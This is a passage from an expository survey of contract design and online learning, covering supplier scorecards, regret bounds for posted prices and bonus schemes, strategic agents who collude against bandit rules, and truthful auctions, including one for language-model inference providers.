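Evidence from real supply chains comes mostly from case studies and surveys. Andrews and Barron cite research which found that in the 1980s Toyota favored suppliers with a good record, that Sun Microsystems used a similar system, and that many manufacturers in a survey allocated business by past performance. Toyota asked several suppliers for proposals for each component and chose among them by proposal quality and past performance. The recent-success rule similarly combines current productivity with the supplier's record.

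The most detailed case they use is a 2004 Harvard Business School study by Kulp, Narayanan and Verkleeren of the supplier scorecard at a manufacturer referred to as Metalcraft. In one decision, the company had at least three comparable suppliers: two that were similar in cost and quality, and a third that was better but more expensive. Metalcraft was reluctant to take business away from a supplier that had performed badly, and it sometimes used a supplier outside its preferred group because the preferred ones couldn't make a part efficiently. These details fit the theory, including its assumption that suppliers are nearly tied.

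*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) uses a shock to the supply of Kenyan roses to test a model of relational contracts, and reports evidence that exporters' reputations matter.

The supply-chain cases can't show why buyers look at past performance. In Andrews and Barron's model, everyone already knows how productive each supplier is, so rewarding a good record serves only to make promises credible. A real buyer may instead keep a scorecard to find out which suppliers are good. A buyer who wants to learn this should count every bad delivery against a supplier, while one who follows the recent-success rule ignores bad deliveries until a rival succeeds. Metalcraft's patience with poor performers looks more like the recent-success rule, but it could also reflect the cost of switching suppliers.

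## Learning what to pay when costs are unknown

When contractors' costs are private, the best prices and menus mostly depend on what the buyer believes about those costs. If she has no reliable beliefs but offers the same kind of job many times, she can learn from which offers contractors accept.

Suppose each job is worth $100 to the principal, and the contractor's cost is always the same amount, somewhere between $0 and $100. Suppose also that he considers only the current offer, so he accepts any price above his cost. A contractor who looked ahead might refuse early offers to get better ones later. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies buyers who look ahead in this way.

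If the principal knows that an agent's cost is between $0 and $100, she can find it by repeatedly halving the range. She first offers $50, then $25 if he accepts or $75 if he refuses, and keeps offering the midpoint of the remaining range. After seven offers, the range is about 78 cents wide.

If his cost is $37, he accepts $50 and $37.50 and refuses the other five offers. A buyer who knew his cost would have paid $37 and gained $63 every time. Each refusal therefore costs her $63, and she overpays by a total of $13.50 on the two jobs that go ahead, so the search costs her $328.50. This total is her *regret*, the gap between what she earned and what the best fixed offer in hindsight would have earned. If she settles on $37.50, her regret grows by 50 cents with each further job.

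Most of this regret comes from refusals, so a better search risks fewer of them. Suppose she has narrowed the range to $10. She now starts at the top of the range and lowers her price by $1 at a time until he refuses. She overpays by at most $10 on each of at most ten offers, which costs her at most $100. The single refusal costs at most another $100. The range is then $1 wide, and she can lower the price by a cent at a time, again losing at most $200. Each stage squares the range as a fraction of $100, from a tenth to a hundredth, then a ten-thousandth, then a hundred-millionth. A buyer with a million jobs to give out therefore needs only one more stage than a buyer with a thousand.

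Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton analysed this problem in 2003 for a seller who posts prices to buyers. The IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits them with starting the study of learning from posted prices. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) states that when every buyer has the same valuation, the lowest achievable regret over T rounds grows as log log T.

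### A new contractor each round

Now suppose a different contractor arrives each round, with a cost drawn from a distribution the buyer doesn't know. One refusal no longer rules out a price, because the next contractor may have a lower cost. The buyer has to try prices repeatedly, and she sees only what happens at the price she offers.

This is a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler at a row of machines sees only the payout of the machine he plays. If he always plays the one that has paid best so far, he may never find a better one, but trying another machine may cost him money.

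If costs are in fact spread evenly from $0 to $100, the best price is still $50, for an average gain of $25 a round. If she earns $22,000 over 1,000 rounds, her regret is $25,000 − $22,000 = $3,000. Her average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but stays the same if regret grows in proportion to it (linear regret).

The table lists the rates for posted prices. The last column gives regret in units of one job's value and leaves out constant factors, so it is useful only for comparing the cases.

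| Contractors' costs | Regret over T rounds | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | log log T | about 4 |
| Random, with a well-behaved distribution | between √T and √(T log T) | 1,000 to 3,700 |
| Random with any distribution, or in any order | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The T^(2/3) rate comes from a trade-off in how many prices the buyer tests. Testing more prices reduces what she loses from the gaps between them, but she needs longer to compare them. Suppose she tests 100 prices, $1 apart. Everyone who would accept the best price would also accept the next test price above it, so she loses at most $1 a round by leaving out the prices in between. But outcomes vary so much from round to round that she needs about 10,000 tries at each price to detect a $1 difference in the average, or a million rounds for all 100 prices.

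She can do better if her average gain changes smoothly with the price. In the example with evenly spread costs, she gains $25 a round at $50, $24.99 at $51 and $24 at $60. Prices near the best one are almost as good, so she needs to test fewer prices and can soon discard those far from the best. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) notes that Kleinberg and Leighton's √(T log T) result requires conditions of this kind on the demand curve, and that no method can beat √T when valuations are random.

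### Learning a bonus scheme

A buyer who posts a price sees whether the contractor accepts it. When effort is hidden, she sees only a result that depends partly on luck, and she may have to choose a separate payment for each possible result.

Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014), in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, studied this problem for platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks like proofreading for pay. Each round, a new worker arrives, sees a contract that pays more for better work, and decides whether to take the task and how hard to work.

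Their algorithm groups contracts with similar payments and tests only the most and least generous contract in each group. Suppose the generous one brings in work worth 60 cents on average for 30 cents in pay, and the stingy one brings in work worth 50 cents for 22 cents. Any contract between them must then gain the principal between 20 cents (50 − 30) and 38 cents (60 − 22) on average. The algorithm most often tests groups that might contain a very good contract. Once it has tested a group enough that random error is smaller than this 18-cent spread, it splits the group into smaller ones, so it examines promising contracts in finer detail than the rest.

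This reasoning requires only that raising the bonus for a given level of quality never makes workers less likely to reach it. Ho and colleagues point out that workers therefore don't have to be perfectly rational.

They compare the algorithm with testing a fixed grid of contracts in a simple case, where a worker who makes an effort may produce good work and one who makes no effort always produces bad work. As with the salesman, the principal should pay only for success, but she doesn't know that she faces this simple case, so she also tests contracts that pay for bad work. If workers respond smoothly to pay, the algorithm's regret grows roughly as T^(3/5), while a fixed grid can't do better than T^(3/4). Over a million tasks, these rates come to the value of about 4,000 and 32,000 tasks.

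The main limitation is that the algorithm is measured only against a list of contracts chosen in advance, such as those that pay in whole cents. Ho and colleagues could not say in general how much better a contract outside the list might be.

### Why a general contract takes so long to learn

Small changes in pay can have large effects. In the publisher's example, a $5 bonus is just enough to make the salesman prepare, and the publisher gains $12 on average. If she offers $4.99, he stops preparing and her average gain falls to about $6. A grid of test contracts could therefore include one very close to the best contract and still miss much of its benefit.

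With a single bonus, she can solve this by rounding up. A bonus of $5.10 also gets him to prepare and costs her only 8 cents more on average. Rounding up also works for linear contracts, because raising the agent's share by one percentage point never costs the principal more than 1% of the highest possible value. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that regret for linear contracts therefore grows as T^(2/3), even if infinitely many results are possible.

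When the principal sets a separate payment for each of several results, rounding up is no longer safe, because a little more pay for a middling result may persuade the agent to stop trying for a good one. Zhu and colleagues found that she can safely move every payment slightly towards what that result is worth to her. This gives the agent a small share of her remaining profit on each result, so he will switch only to actions that don't reduce that profit on average. She therefore loses little more than that share. They choose test contracts so that a small move in roughly this direction leads from any contract to one of them. With m possible results, their regret grows no faster than T^(1−1/(2m+1)), apart from a logarithm and a factor of √m.

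Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, found that the exact rate is T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. The next table gives the number of rounds needed at this rate to reduce the average regret to a tenth of the best result's value, again ignoring constant factors.

| Possible results | Rounds, any contract | Rounds, linear contracts only |
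|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

The drawback, as before, is that the best linear contract may earn her less than the best general one.

No algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. In the hardest problems, the agent has an enormous number of possible actions and chooses each one only when the payments fall within a small region. One action costs him slightly less than the principal expects, so a better contract is available in that action's region, but she learns nothing about it from offers outside the region. With five possible results, four differences between payments determine what the agent does. If the principal distinguishes ten levels of each difference, she has 10⁴ regions to search, and because luck affects the results, she needs about 100 rounds in each, or about a million in total.

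Zhu and colleagues had already concluded that the number of rounds must grow exponentially with the number of results. Ai and colleagues found that their proof fails when there are more than two results, and replaced it. They note that when employers grade performance, finer grades may allow a better contract but can also make it much harder to find. By the rates in the table, moving from three grades to five could multiply the rounds needed by 100.

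The problem is much easier when agents can only work or shirk. In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) assume that the principal knows how effort affects the results but not how costly effort is to each agent. Regret then grows as T^(2/3) regardless of the number of possible results, even if the agents arrive in the worst possible order. If every agent has the same unknown cost, the rate falls to √T, up to logarithmic factors.

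That is still far more than log log T, because the publisher can't tell from a single sale whether a salesman prepared. She has to repeat each bonus many times to learn whether it is high enough. If she could see her average gain from each contract instead of one result, her regret with linear contracts would again grow only as log log T, according to *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025).

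### When no amount of testing is enough

Workers may not arrive at random. For instance, they may share tips on an online forum and turn up in groups. In *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*, Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025) therefore let different kinds of agents arrive in any order. The principal sees which task each agent chooses but not what kind of agent he is. In the basic version, she can pay extra for only one task at a time.

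If the principal doesn't know how each kind of agent responds to pay, her regret can be linear. In their example, converted to dollars, tasks A, B and C are worth $100, $50 and nothing to her. Without extra pay, 40% of agents choose C and 60% choose B. Both kinds would switch to A for the same payment, which is between $70 and $71, say $70.40. We assume an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers.

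- If she pays exactly $70.40 for A, the first kind switches to A and the second stays with B. She gains $41.84 on average.
- If she pays a cent less, the first kind goes back to C, and she gains $30.
- If she pays a cent more, the second kind also switches to A, and she gains $29.59.

Halving the range brings the principal closer to the right amount, but she gains nothing from being close. If the amount can be any number between $70 and $71, she will almost certainly never hit it exactly. The same problem arises when the agents arrive in random order, so the order of arrival doesn't cause it.

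The trap depends on her paying for only one task. If she could offer $71 for A and $1 for B, the first kind would choose A and the second would choose B, whatever the exact amount was. She would gain $41 on average, close to the maximum. The extra payment for B leaves her a margin for error, as in Zhu and colleagues' safe changes.

Liu and colleagues give two other conditions that make learning possible when she can pay for only one task. The first is that she knows how each kind of agent responds to every offer, though not which kind will arrive next. With K kinds and N tasks, regret then grows as the smaller of √(KT log N) and K√T, up to logarithmic factors. The second is that a slightly higher payment for a task makes agents only slightly more likely to choose it. A small error in the payment then adds little regret, and total regret grows as T^(2/3) even if she doesn't know their responses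 in advance. This condition seems realistic for a large group of people with varied tastes.

### Costs that vary from job to job

So far every job has been alike. But a plumber's cost might depend on the length of pipe and the number of floors, at rates per metre and per floor that the buyer doesn't know. She can see the length and the number of floors before she makes each offer, and she can use what she learns on one job to price the next.

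If the contractor can only accept or refuse, learning costs that depend on a job's features is almost as easy as learning a single cost. With d features, regret grows roughly as d log log T, even if an adversary chooses the jobs. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* that regret can grow much faster when the contractor has a third option. In their model, the buyer offers the contractor a share of the job's value and sees which option he picks. With three options and only two features, her regret must grow at least as fast as T^(1/4).

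One option can hide the cost of another. Suppose the plumber can refuse, do a standard repair worth $100 that costs him $80, or do a full repair worth $150 that costs him somewhere between $110 and $210. If the buyer offers him 80% of the value, he does the full repair only if it costs him $120 or less. If he does the standard repair, she has ruled out only a tenth of the range. Even if she offered him the whole value, he would do the full repair only if it cost him $130 or less. She therefore can't find out whether it costs $140 or $200 by changing the share, although knowing this might help her price a later job with different features. An adversary can choose a series of such jobs, so that she learns little from each and loses something every time.

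T^(1/4) grows much faster than log log T, but over a million rounds it comes to only about 32 jobs' worth of value. With four options instead of three, the minimum regret rises towards √T as the number of features grows. Feng and colleagues' algorithm guarantees only that regret grows no faster than T^(1−1/(2d+1)), which for two features comes to about 63,000 jobs' worth over a million rounds. The lowest achievable regret in this model could therefore be anywhere in a wide range.

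### An agent who learns by trial and error

In all these models, each agent knows his own best response to the current offer. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which the principal knows the agent's options and the same agent returns every round, learning from experience what to do. The paper's example is an intern, who doesn't know at first how much effort the job requires or what will count as good work.

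Some research focuses on *mean-based* learners, who rarely choose an action that would have earned them clearly less than another over all the rounds so far. Many standard learning algorithms work this way. Such an agent does well if the contract stays the same but reacts slowly when it changes, and the principal can exploit the delay.

Suppose a project is worth $600 if it succeeds. The agent can idle, which always fails; make a moderate effort, which costs him $100 and succeeds half the time; or make a full effort, which costs him $300 and always succeeds. The best fixed contract pays him either a third of the value, which is just enough to induce moderate effort, or two thirds, which is just enough to induce full effort. Either share earns the principal $200 a round on average.

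She can do better over 100 rounds by changing the contract halfway.

1. For 50 rounds, she offers slightly more than two thirds. The agent makes a full effort, and she earns about $200 a round. Full and moderate effort would each have earned him about $5,000 by then.
2. She then stops paying him. Each further round takes $300 off the record of full effort but only $100 off that of moderate effort, so he switches to moderate effort.
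3. Moderate effort still has a better record than idling until round 100, so he keeps working for nothing. She earns $300 a round on average.

The principal averages $250 a round over the 100 rounds, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract. The agent ends up with roughly nothing because the unpaid work uses up his earlier profit.

In what Guruganesh and colleagues call a *free-fall contract*, the principal offers the agent a fixed share for a while and then nothing. They prove that when she uses only linear contracts, no scheme beats the best free-fall contract. In some other cases, the agent also earns more than under the best fixed contract.

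If the agent learns more carefully, no changing contract earns the principal more in the long run than the best fixed one. Such an agent checks, for each action he has taken, whether another action would have been better in exactly those rounds. In the example, he would notice that moderate effort had earned him nothing in the unpaid rounds and that idling would have spared him the cost. A person who saw his pay drop to zero would probably also stop working at once, so the model of the less careful learner is more plausible where rewards are hard to observe, as for the intern.

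The principal also needs to know when the relationship will end. If she plans for 100 rounds but the project stops after 50, she gains nothing over the fixed contract. If it lasts for 200 rounds and she doesn't start paying again, the agent idles through the second hundred, and her average falls to $125. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the more uncertain she is about the length, the smaller the advantage she can guarantee. For any percentage improvement over the best fixed contract, there is a range of possible lengths so wide that no scheme, even a randomized one, can guarantee that improvement throughout it. If the range is narrower, she can guarantee some improvement, but it may be very small.

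## Learning whom to hire when agents look ahead

A furniture maker hires one of two sales agents each month and pays him half of what he brings in. She doesn't know which agent is better, so she compares their results and gives more work to whoever does well. The bandit rules in the last section would help her do this, but their guarantees don't cover agents who plan ahead. An agent who knows that this month's results affect next month's work may try harder, hold back, or agree with his rival not to compete.

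*Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) studies this problem for k agents and T rounds. Its running example is a college endowment that chooses among fund managers. Before the first round, the principal fixes one contract for the whole relationship and announces the rule she will use to choose agents. Each round then has four steps.

1. She hires one of the agents, or nobody, in which case she earns nothing that round.
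2. The agent she hires chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Each extra bit of effort costs him at least as much as the one before.
3. His effort and outside events, such as the state of the market, produce a return between −1 and 1.
4. She receives the return and pays him according to the contract. She never sees his effort, and she doesn't learn what another agent would have returned.

The agents know one another's costs of effort, but the principal doesn't, and her rule doesn't use them. The agents also see the outside events and how hard the hired agent worked. Each agent's beliefs about future events may be wrong. The contract can be linear or give the agent a smaller share of each additional dollar.

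### Comparing a rule with a guaranteed job

Suppose that either sales agent brings in 100a dollars a month on average if he makes an effort of a, and that this effort costs him the equivalent of 50a² dollars. If he had the job permanently and kept half of what he brought in, he would gain 50a − 50a² dollars a month. He would gain the most with an effort of one half, which would bring in $50 a month and leave the furniture maker with $25.

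Now suppose she tries to be fair by favoring whichever agent has earned less so far. An agent who does well then gets less future work. If each extra dollar he brings in lowers his future profit by 20 cents, he gains 30a − 50a² from effort a, so he chooses an effort of 0.3. Either agent brings in $30, and she keeps $15.

The principal's ordinary regret is zero because, given how hard both agents worked, she would have earned just as much by hiring the other one. But she could have earned $10 a month more by promising either agent the job permanently.

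Ordinary regret doesn't capture this because it compares her earnings with what she would have earned by choosing differently while the agents still responded to her original choices, which is impossible. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out this flaw and proposed *policy regret*, the gap between what she earned and what she would have earned from the best fixed choice if the agents had responded to it. The furniture maker's policy regret is $10 a month.

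For Collina and colleagues, a fixed choice means hiring one agent in every round under the same contract. U(f) is the principal's total earnings under her rule f, and U(i) is her total if agent i is guaranteed the job in every round. Her policy regret is the largest U(i) minus U(f). Both totals assume the same outside events, and in each case the agents play an equilibrium, meaning none of them could gain by changing only his own plan. If there are several equilibria, Collina and colleagues use the one in which she earns least.

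Low policy regret does not always imply low ordinary regret either, a question that *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines. Suppose a supplier does good work only if the buyer paid him fairly the month before. Always paying fairly may be her best fixed policy, and if she follows it, her policy regret is zero. But her ordinary regret is large, because in any single month she would have earned more by underpaying him if his behavior had stayed the same.

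No rule can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who responds only to the principal's first choice. If there are two agents, her rule must start with one of them at least half the time. Suppose every later return is zero if she starts with that agent and the maximum if she starts with the other, whoever she hires afterward. On average she loses at least half of what she could have earned. Her ordinary regret is still zero, because both agents offer the same return in every round.

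The principal can do better if the agents respond only to her last few choices. She can then keep each agent for many rounds in a row and judge him by his average performance, and her policy regret grows as T^(2/3). This method doesn't cover agents who plan over the whole relationship, because their responses may depend on everything that has happened. Collina and colleagues instead rely on the agents' self-interest, since an agent who wants to earn money has no reason to behave like the opponent in Arora and colleagues' proof.

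### Why competition for the job can raise effort

Repeated games usually have many equilibria, because players can sustain many kinds of behavior with threats and promises. Collina and colleagues consider only *non-responsive* equilibria, in which an agent's effort may depend on outside events but not on what the other agents have done. They prove that the game always has at least one such equilibrium.

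Collina and colleagues first assume that agents can use only plans of this kind. A standard theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, although the agents may have to choose their effort at random. Next, they replace each random effort with its average. Suppose a sales agent makes an effort of 0.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half. His effort costs him $10 on average, while a steady 0.4 costs him $8. They assume that the probability of each result changes linearly with effort, so the steady effort produces the same mix of results. He is better off, and his rivals' prospects don't change.

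The last step is to let the agents react to one another again. No agent gains from this if the others keep to their plans, because those plans no longer involve chance and he can already work out what the others have done from the outside events and the principal's random draws.

Under a *monotone selection rule*, such as the recent-success rule, a better result never lowers an agent's chance of being hired later. A hired agent therefore works at least as hard as he would in a guaranteed job. If he were working less, extra effort would raise his earnings this month, net of the cost of that effort, and could increase his future work but not reduce it.

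Suppose each extra dollar a sales agent brings in now raises his future profit by 20 cents. With effort a, he gains 70a − 50a², so he chooses an effort of 0.7 and brings in $70. The furniture maker keeps $35, compared with $25 if the agent had a guaranteed job and $15 under the rule that favored the lower earner.

A bandit rule with a regret guarantee earns the principal nearly as much as the best single agent would have returned at the effort he actually exerted. At that effort, he returns at least as much on average as he would have if guaranteed the job. So as long as the principal keeps part of every extra dollar, she earns nearly as much as she would have by guaranteeing him the job. If her ordinary regret is at most R(T), her policy regret is also at most R(T).

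### What the guarantee is worth

To get a definite figure, Collina and colleagues build a monotone rule. In a small fraction of rounds, the principal picks an agent completely at random and records the result. In the other rounds, she favors agents with good recorded results, and her odds shift gradually as more results come in. Her policy regret is then at most

2√k × (log k)^(1/4) × T^(3/4)

The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The table gives the bound for four agents, with the rate of random hiring that minimizes it. A loss of 1 equals the best possible return from one round.

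| Rounds | Rounds with a random hire | Average loss per round, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22% | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 0.14 |
| 100,000,000 | 2% | 0.043 |

Even these losses are slightly too low for some contracts. The proof assumes that the principal's highest and lowest possible earnings in a round differ by at most 1, but returns can lie between −1 and 1. If the agent takes half of every gain and bears half of every loss, the principal's share stays between −0.5 and 0.5 and the table is correct. If he takes only a tenth of each, her share ranges from −0.9 to 0.9, and the losses in the table rise to 0.78, 0.25 and 0.078.

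The guarantee is of little use to someone who hires once a month, since 10,000 months is more than 800 years. It could matter to an online platform that assigns millions of small tasks. The guarantee is also a worst case, and the benchmark leaves out any extra effort that competition produces. In the sales example, competition earns the furniture maker an extra $10 a month, or 0.1 on this scale, which is more than the largest possible average loss over 100 million rounds. But the theorem shows only that effort won't fall below the guaranteed-job level, not how far it will rise.

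Ordinary bandit rules can achieve regret that grows roughly as √T. Collina and colleagues don't show that a monotone rule's regret must grow faster than that, so a better monotone rule may exist.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The existence proof depends on the assumption that results change linearly with effort. If half a day's work on a sales pitch achieves nothing and a full day's work often wins the order, an agent may prefer to spend a full day on half the pitches rather than half a day on each. Replacing his random effort with its average would then make him worse off, and the proof would fail.

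The claim about higher effort also has a gap, because Collina and colleagues assume only that effort raises the *average* return under given conditions. Suppose the furniture maker drops any agent who has ever lost her money, and hard work means pursuing bigger deals, which bring in more on average but sometimes end in a loss. The rule is monotone, because a better result never lowers an agent's chance of being rehired. But working hard makes an agent more likely to be dropped, so he may do less of it than he would in a guaranteed job. The argument works if extra effort never makes the return less likely to reach any given level.

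The model also assumes that the agents know a great deal about one another. A fund manager can follow the market and look up his rivals' published returns, but he can hardly observe how hard they work or what they expect the market to do. The principal doesn't need to know the agents' costs or beliefs, and her guarantee holds even if those beliefs are wrong.

She still has to choose a contract, and the theorem doesn't help her with that. If she offers the sales agents 1% of what they bring in, the rule guarantees her only about as much as the best of them would earn her for 1%. She could try to learn the right share at the same time by treating each pairing of an agent and a share as a separate option. But an agent who worked hard for 10% would show her that she needn't offer him 20%, which is the ratchet effect again. Even without this problem, learning a contract can be slow, as Ai and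 colleagues found.

The most questionable assumption is that the agents won't collude. Collina and colleagues prove that a non-responsive equilibrium exists, but the agents might play a different one.

### Agents who keep part of the return

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly a learning rule can do when agents collude. In the model, the hired agent receives the return and decides how much to hand over to the principal, who sees only what she gets. No contract rewards him for handing over more, so an agent with a guaranteed job would keep everything.

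Suppose one agent earns $100 from every job and another earns $80, and the principal uses a bandit rule with low regret. If the agents compete, the better one gives the principal slightly more than $80 per job, gets nearly all the work and keeps about $20 a round. If both agents give her nothing, she has no reason to prefer either and may divide the work equally. The better agent then keeps $50 a round on average, and the other keeps $40.

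If the agents can see what each of them hands over, each can deter cheating by threatening to hand over everything once the other hands over anything. If the weaker agent cheats and the better one starts handing over $100, whatever the weaker agent keeps from a job is money the principal would have received by hiring his rival, so it adds to her regret. Since her rule keeps regret low, he can keep very little in total. By the same reasoning, the better agent could keep only about $20 a round if he cheated. The agreement therefore holds because she uses a good learning rule.

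Agents can maintain a similar agreement even if they see only who gets each job. An agent who has had less work, and is less likely to be hired next, hands over a small amount, which leads the principal back towards splitting the jobs equally. If the split becomes too uneven, that agent starts handing over everything. With two agents and 100 million rounds, the small amount in Braverman and colleagues' proof can be as low as 2% of the largest possible return, and the principal earns hardly more than that on average.

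K agents can collude by sharing the work equally if the best agent's average return exceeds the second-best's by no more than 1/K of the best agent's return. Two agents can collude however large the gap between their returns, by dividing the work unevenly. For example, if their average returns are $100 and $30 a round, the better agent can take 77% of the jobs and keep an average of $77 a round, compared with $70 if they compete.

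The agents may not even need a public record of who got which job if they can send one another messages. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) shows that they can then still keep almost all the value they produce, whichever low-regret rule the principal uses. The main difficulty was designing a way to communicate in which no agent would gain by lying.

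These findings don't contradict Collina and colleagues' theorem, which covers non-responsive equilibria. The colluding agents adjust to how the work has been divided, and a non-responsive equilibrium rules that out, even though the agents in Collina and colleagues' model see enough to collude. If each agent's plan ignored what the others had done, the agreement would collapse, because the better agent could hand over $1 per job, get nearly all the work in the long run and keep $99 a round without his rival retaliating.

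Without a contract, policy regret would be a useless measure. An agent with a guaranteed job would give the principal nothing, so a principal who earned nothing would have no policy regret. With a contract, an agent who colludes by working less than he would in a guaranteed job earns less from that round. Collina and colleagues don't calculate how much the principal could still lose to collusion.

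Braverman and colleagues prove only that a bad equilibrium exists. They leave open whether a low-regret rule can also have an equilibrium in which the principal does well.

### Workers who cannot see one another

A principal can make collusion harder by limiting what the agents know about one another. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) studies online labor markets such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Uber, where a worker sees his own jobs but not who gets the others. Each worker wants as many jobs as possible for as little effort as possible. The platform can't vary his pay, so future work is his only incentive.

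In this setting, two standard bandit rules, both monotone, have an equilibrium in which the best workers give essentially their best performance. Under the first, the platform usually hires the worker with the best record but occasionally tries one at random. Under the second, known as UCB, it judges workers more optimistically when their records are short. The basic result requires that at least two workers can reach the top standard and that everyone knows what this standard is, as with a five-star rating.

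Esmaeili and colleagues also consider workers who don't follow the equilibrium. If at least one worker is honest and never deliberately lowers his quality, the platform earns at least about as much as the best honest worker would produce on his own. Collina and colleagues' theorem doesn't provide this guarantee when agents depart from equilibrium.

### Demanding the second-best return

A principal who can't prevent her agents from coordinating can hold an auction instead of using ordinary bandit rules. Braverman and colleagues design one for agents who know their own average returns.

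1. Each agent does one trial job, and the amount he hands over is his bid.
2. The highest bidder gets nearly all the remaining work, as long as he hands over the second-highest bid each time.
3. At the end, each agent gets some free jobs and keeps all the proceeds. The number of free jobs rises with the logarithm of his bid.

The free jobs give agents a reason to bid honestly. Suppose returns are measured as fractions of the largest possible return, and an agent whose average return is μ bids w. If he raises his bid slightly, he gives up the increase now and gains μ/w times as much from the extra free jobs. He therefore stops raising his bid at w = μ.

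In the $100 and $80 example, the principal receives about $80 a round. Braverman and colleagues prove that no auction with honest bidding can guarantee her the second-best agent's average return plus any fixed fraction of the gap between that and the best agent's. If some agents always hand over everything, a modified auction guarantees her the best average return among them whenever that is higher.

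The auction fails if the agents' returns change later, because all the learning happens at the start. The winner must also hand over the agreed amount even when a job brings in less, which he can't do in many trades. For example, an online shop can hide a sale from an advertiser but can't invent one.

Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, study agents who can never hand over more than they receive. The principal tries the agents in turn and drops any whose record is clearly worse than the best agent's. An agent who keeps money for himself risks being dropped sooner, so a smaller bonus is enough to make him honest. The last agent left must keep his average at least about as high as the runner-up's was, or he loses the job and his bonus.

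Each agent then does best by handing over everything and collecting his bonus at the end. The principal's regret, measured against the second-best agent's average return and counting the bonuses as a cost, grows no faster than √(KT log T). The earlier approach gave T^(2/3) under the same restriction. If the agents' average returns differ clearly, her regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

### What honest bids cost a learner

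Auctions become harder to design when the principal has to learn something that the bidders don't know either. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) considers a website that shows one ad at a time. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, but nobody knows at first how often users will click on each ad. The advertisers bid once, and the website then has to find the most valuable ad. A buyer has a similar problem when it asks contractors for their costs while learning how good their work is.

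Suppose users click on ad A 5% of the time and on ad B 4% of the time, and the advertisers bid $2 and $1 per click. Showing A is worth 10 cents on average and showing B 4 cents, so A wins. To make honest bids worthwhile, the website should charge A's advertiser the lowest bid that would still have won, which is 80 cents per click.

Calculating this price requires knowing what the website would have done if A had bid less. It might have shown B more often early on, which could have changed its estimate of B's click rate and the winning bid. The website can't find out, because it has no data on whether users would have clicked on an ad it didn't show.

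Babaioff and colleagues prove that this prevents the website from using bids to choose which ad to show in any round whose result influences later choices. The result holds under mild technical conditions for two advertisers and deterministic rules, when an honest bid must be best however the clicks turn out. The website can satisfy this restriction on bids by showing each ad equally often for a while and only then using the bids to choose a winner.

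Regret then grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), compared with √T for a website that knows what each click is worth. Regret here is the value lost to the website and advertisers together, not the website's lost revenue.

The website can avoid much of this loss by randomizing its auction. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2010) gives randomized auctions that encourage honest bids and have the same regret guarantees as the best bandit rules when click probabilities are fixed. It also proves that deterministic rules can't match these guarantees if honest bidding must be best for every possible pattern of clicks. The paper shows that UCB and similar rules are monotone in the bids, meaning that a higher bid never reduces an advertiser's clicks on average. Collina and colleagues need rules that are monotone in an agent's results. But their agents can change how hard they work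 over time, so a regret guarantee that assumes fixed probabilities isn't enough.

### Bidding to answer questions

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) applies a similar auction to companies that run language models. In its example, two companies offer equally good answers at 6 and 7 cents per token, while their costs are 1 and 4 cents. A user who picks the cheaper one pays 6 cents. If the two competed for the task, the price could fall to 4 cents, below which the second company would lose money.

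Their platform collects a bid from each provider before every query. In some rounds, it picks at random among providers it has rarely tried and pays the maximum price. In the others, it picks the lowest bidder among providers that might still meet the user's quality standard, with an allowance for those it has tried less often. As in an ordinary second-price auction, it pays the winner the highest bid that would still have won, up to the maximum price.

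The providers also learn, since they don't know at first what a typical query will cost them. Rontogiannis and colleagues show that a provider does best to bid its current estimate of its cost when it doesn't know how its rivals perform or how many queries will come. With high probability, nearly all queries eventually go to the cheapest provider that meets the standard. That provider's profit per query approaches the difference between its average cost and that of the next cheapest qualified provider.

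In experiments with Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and general questions, this gap varied widely with the task and the required quality. Users may pay less than under fixed prices when providers have similar costs, but may pay more when one provider is much cheaper than the rest.

The platform must be able to grade every answer reliably, as it can for code with automated tests. The model also treats each provider's quality as fixed, so no provider can win with a low bid and then do careless work. The sales agents could do that if the furniture maker let them bid for the job. Collina and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover her case either, because it assumes that every agent works under the same contract.

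## Choosing among fund managers who cannot be made to repay losses

A fund manager can lose much of his client's money in a bad year, whereas a sales agent who has a bad month only brings in little. The fund manager usually doesn't have to repay any of the loss.

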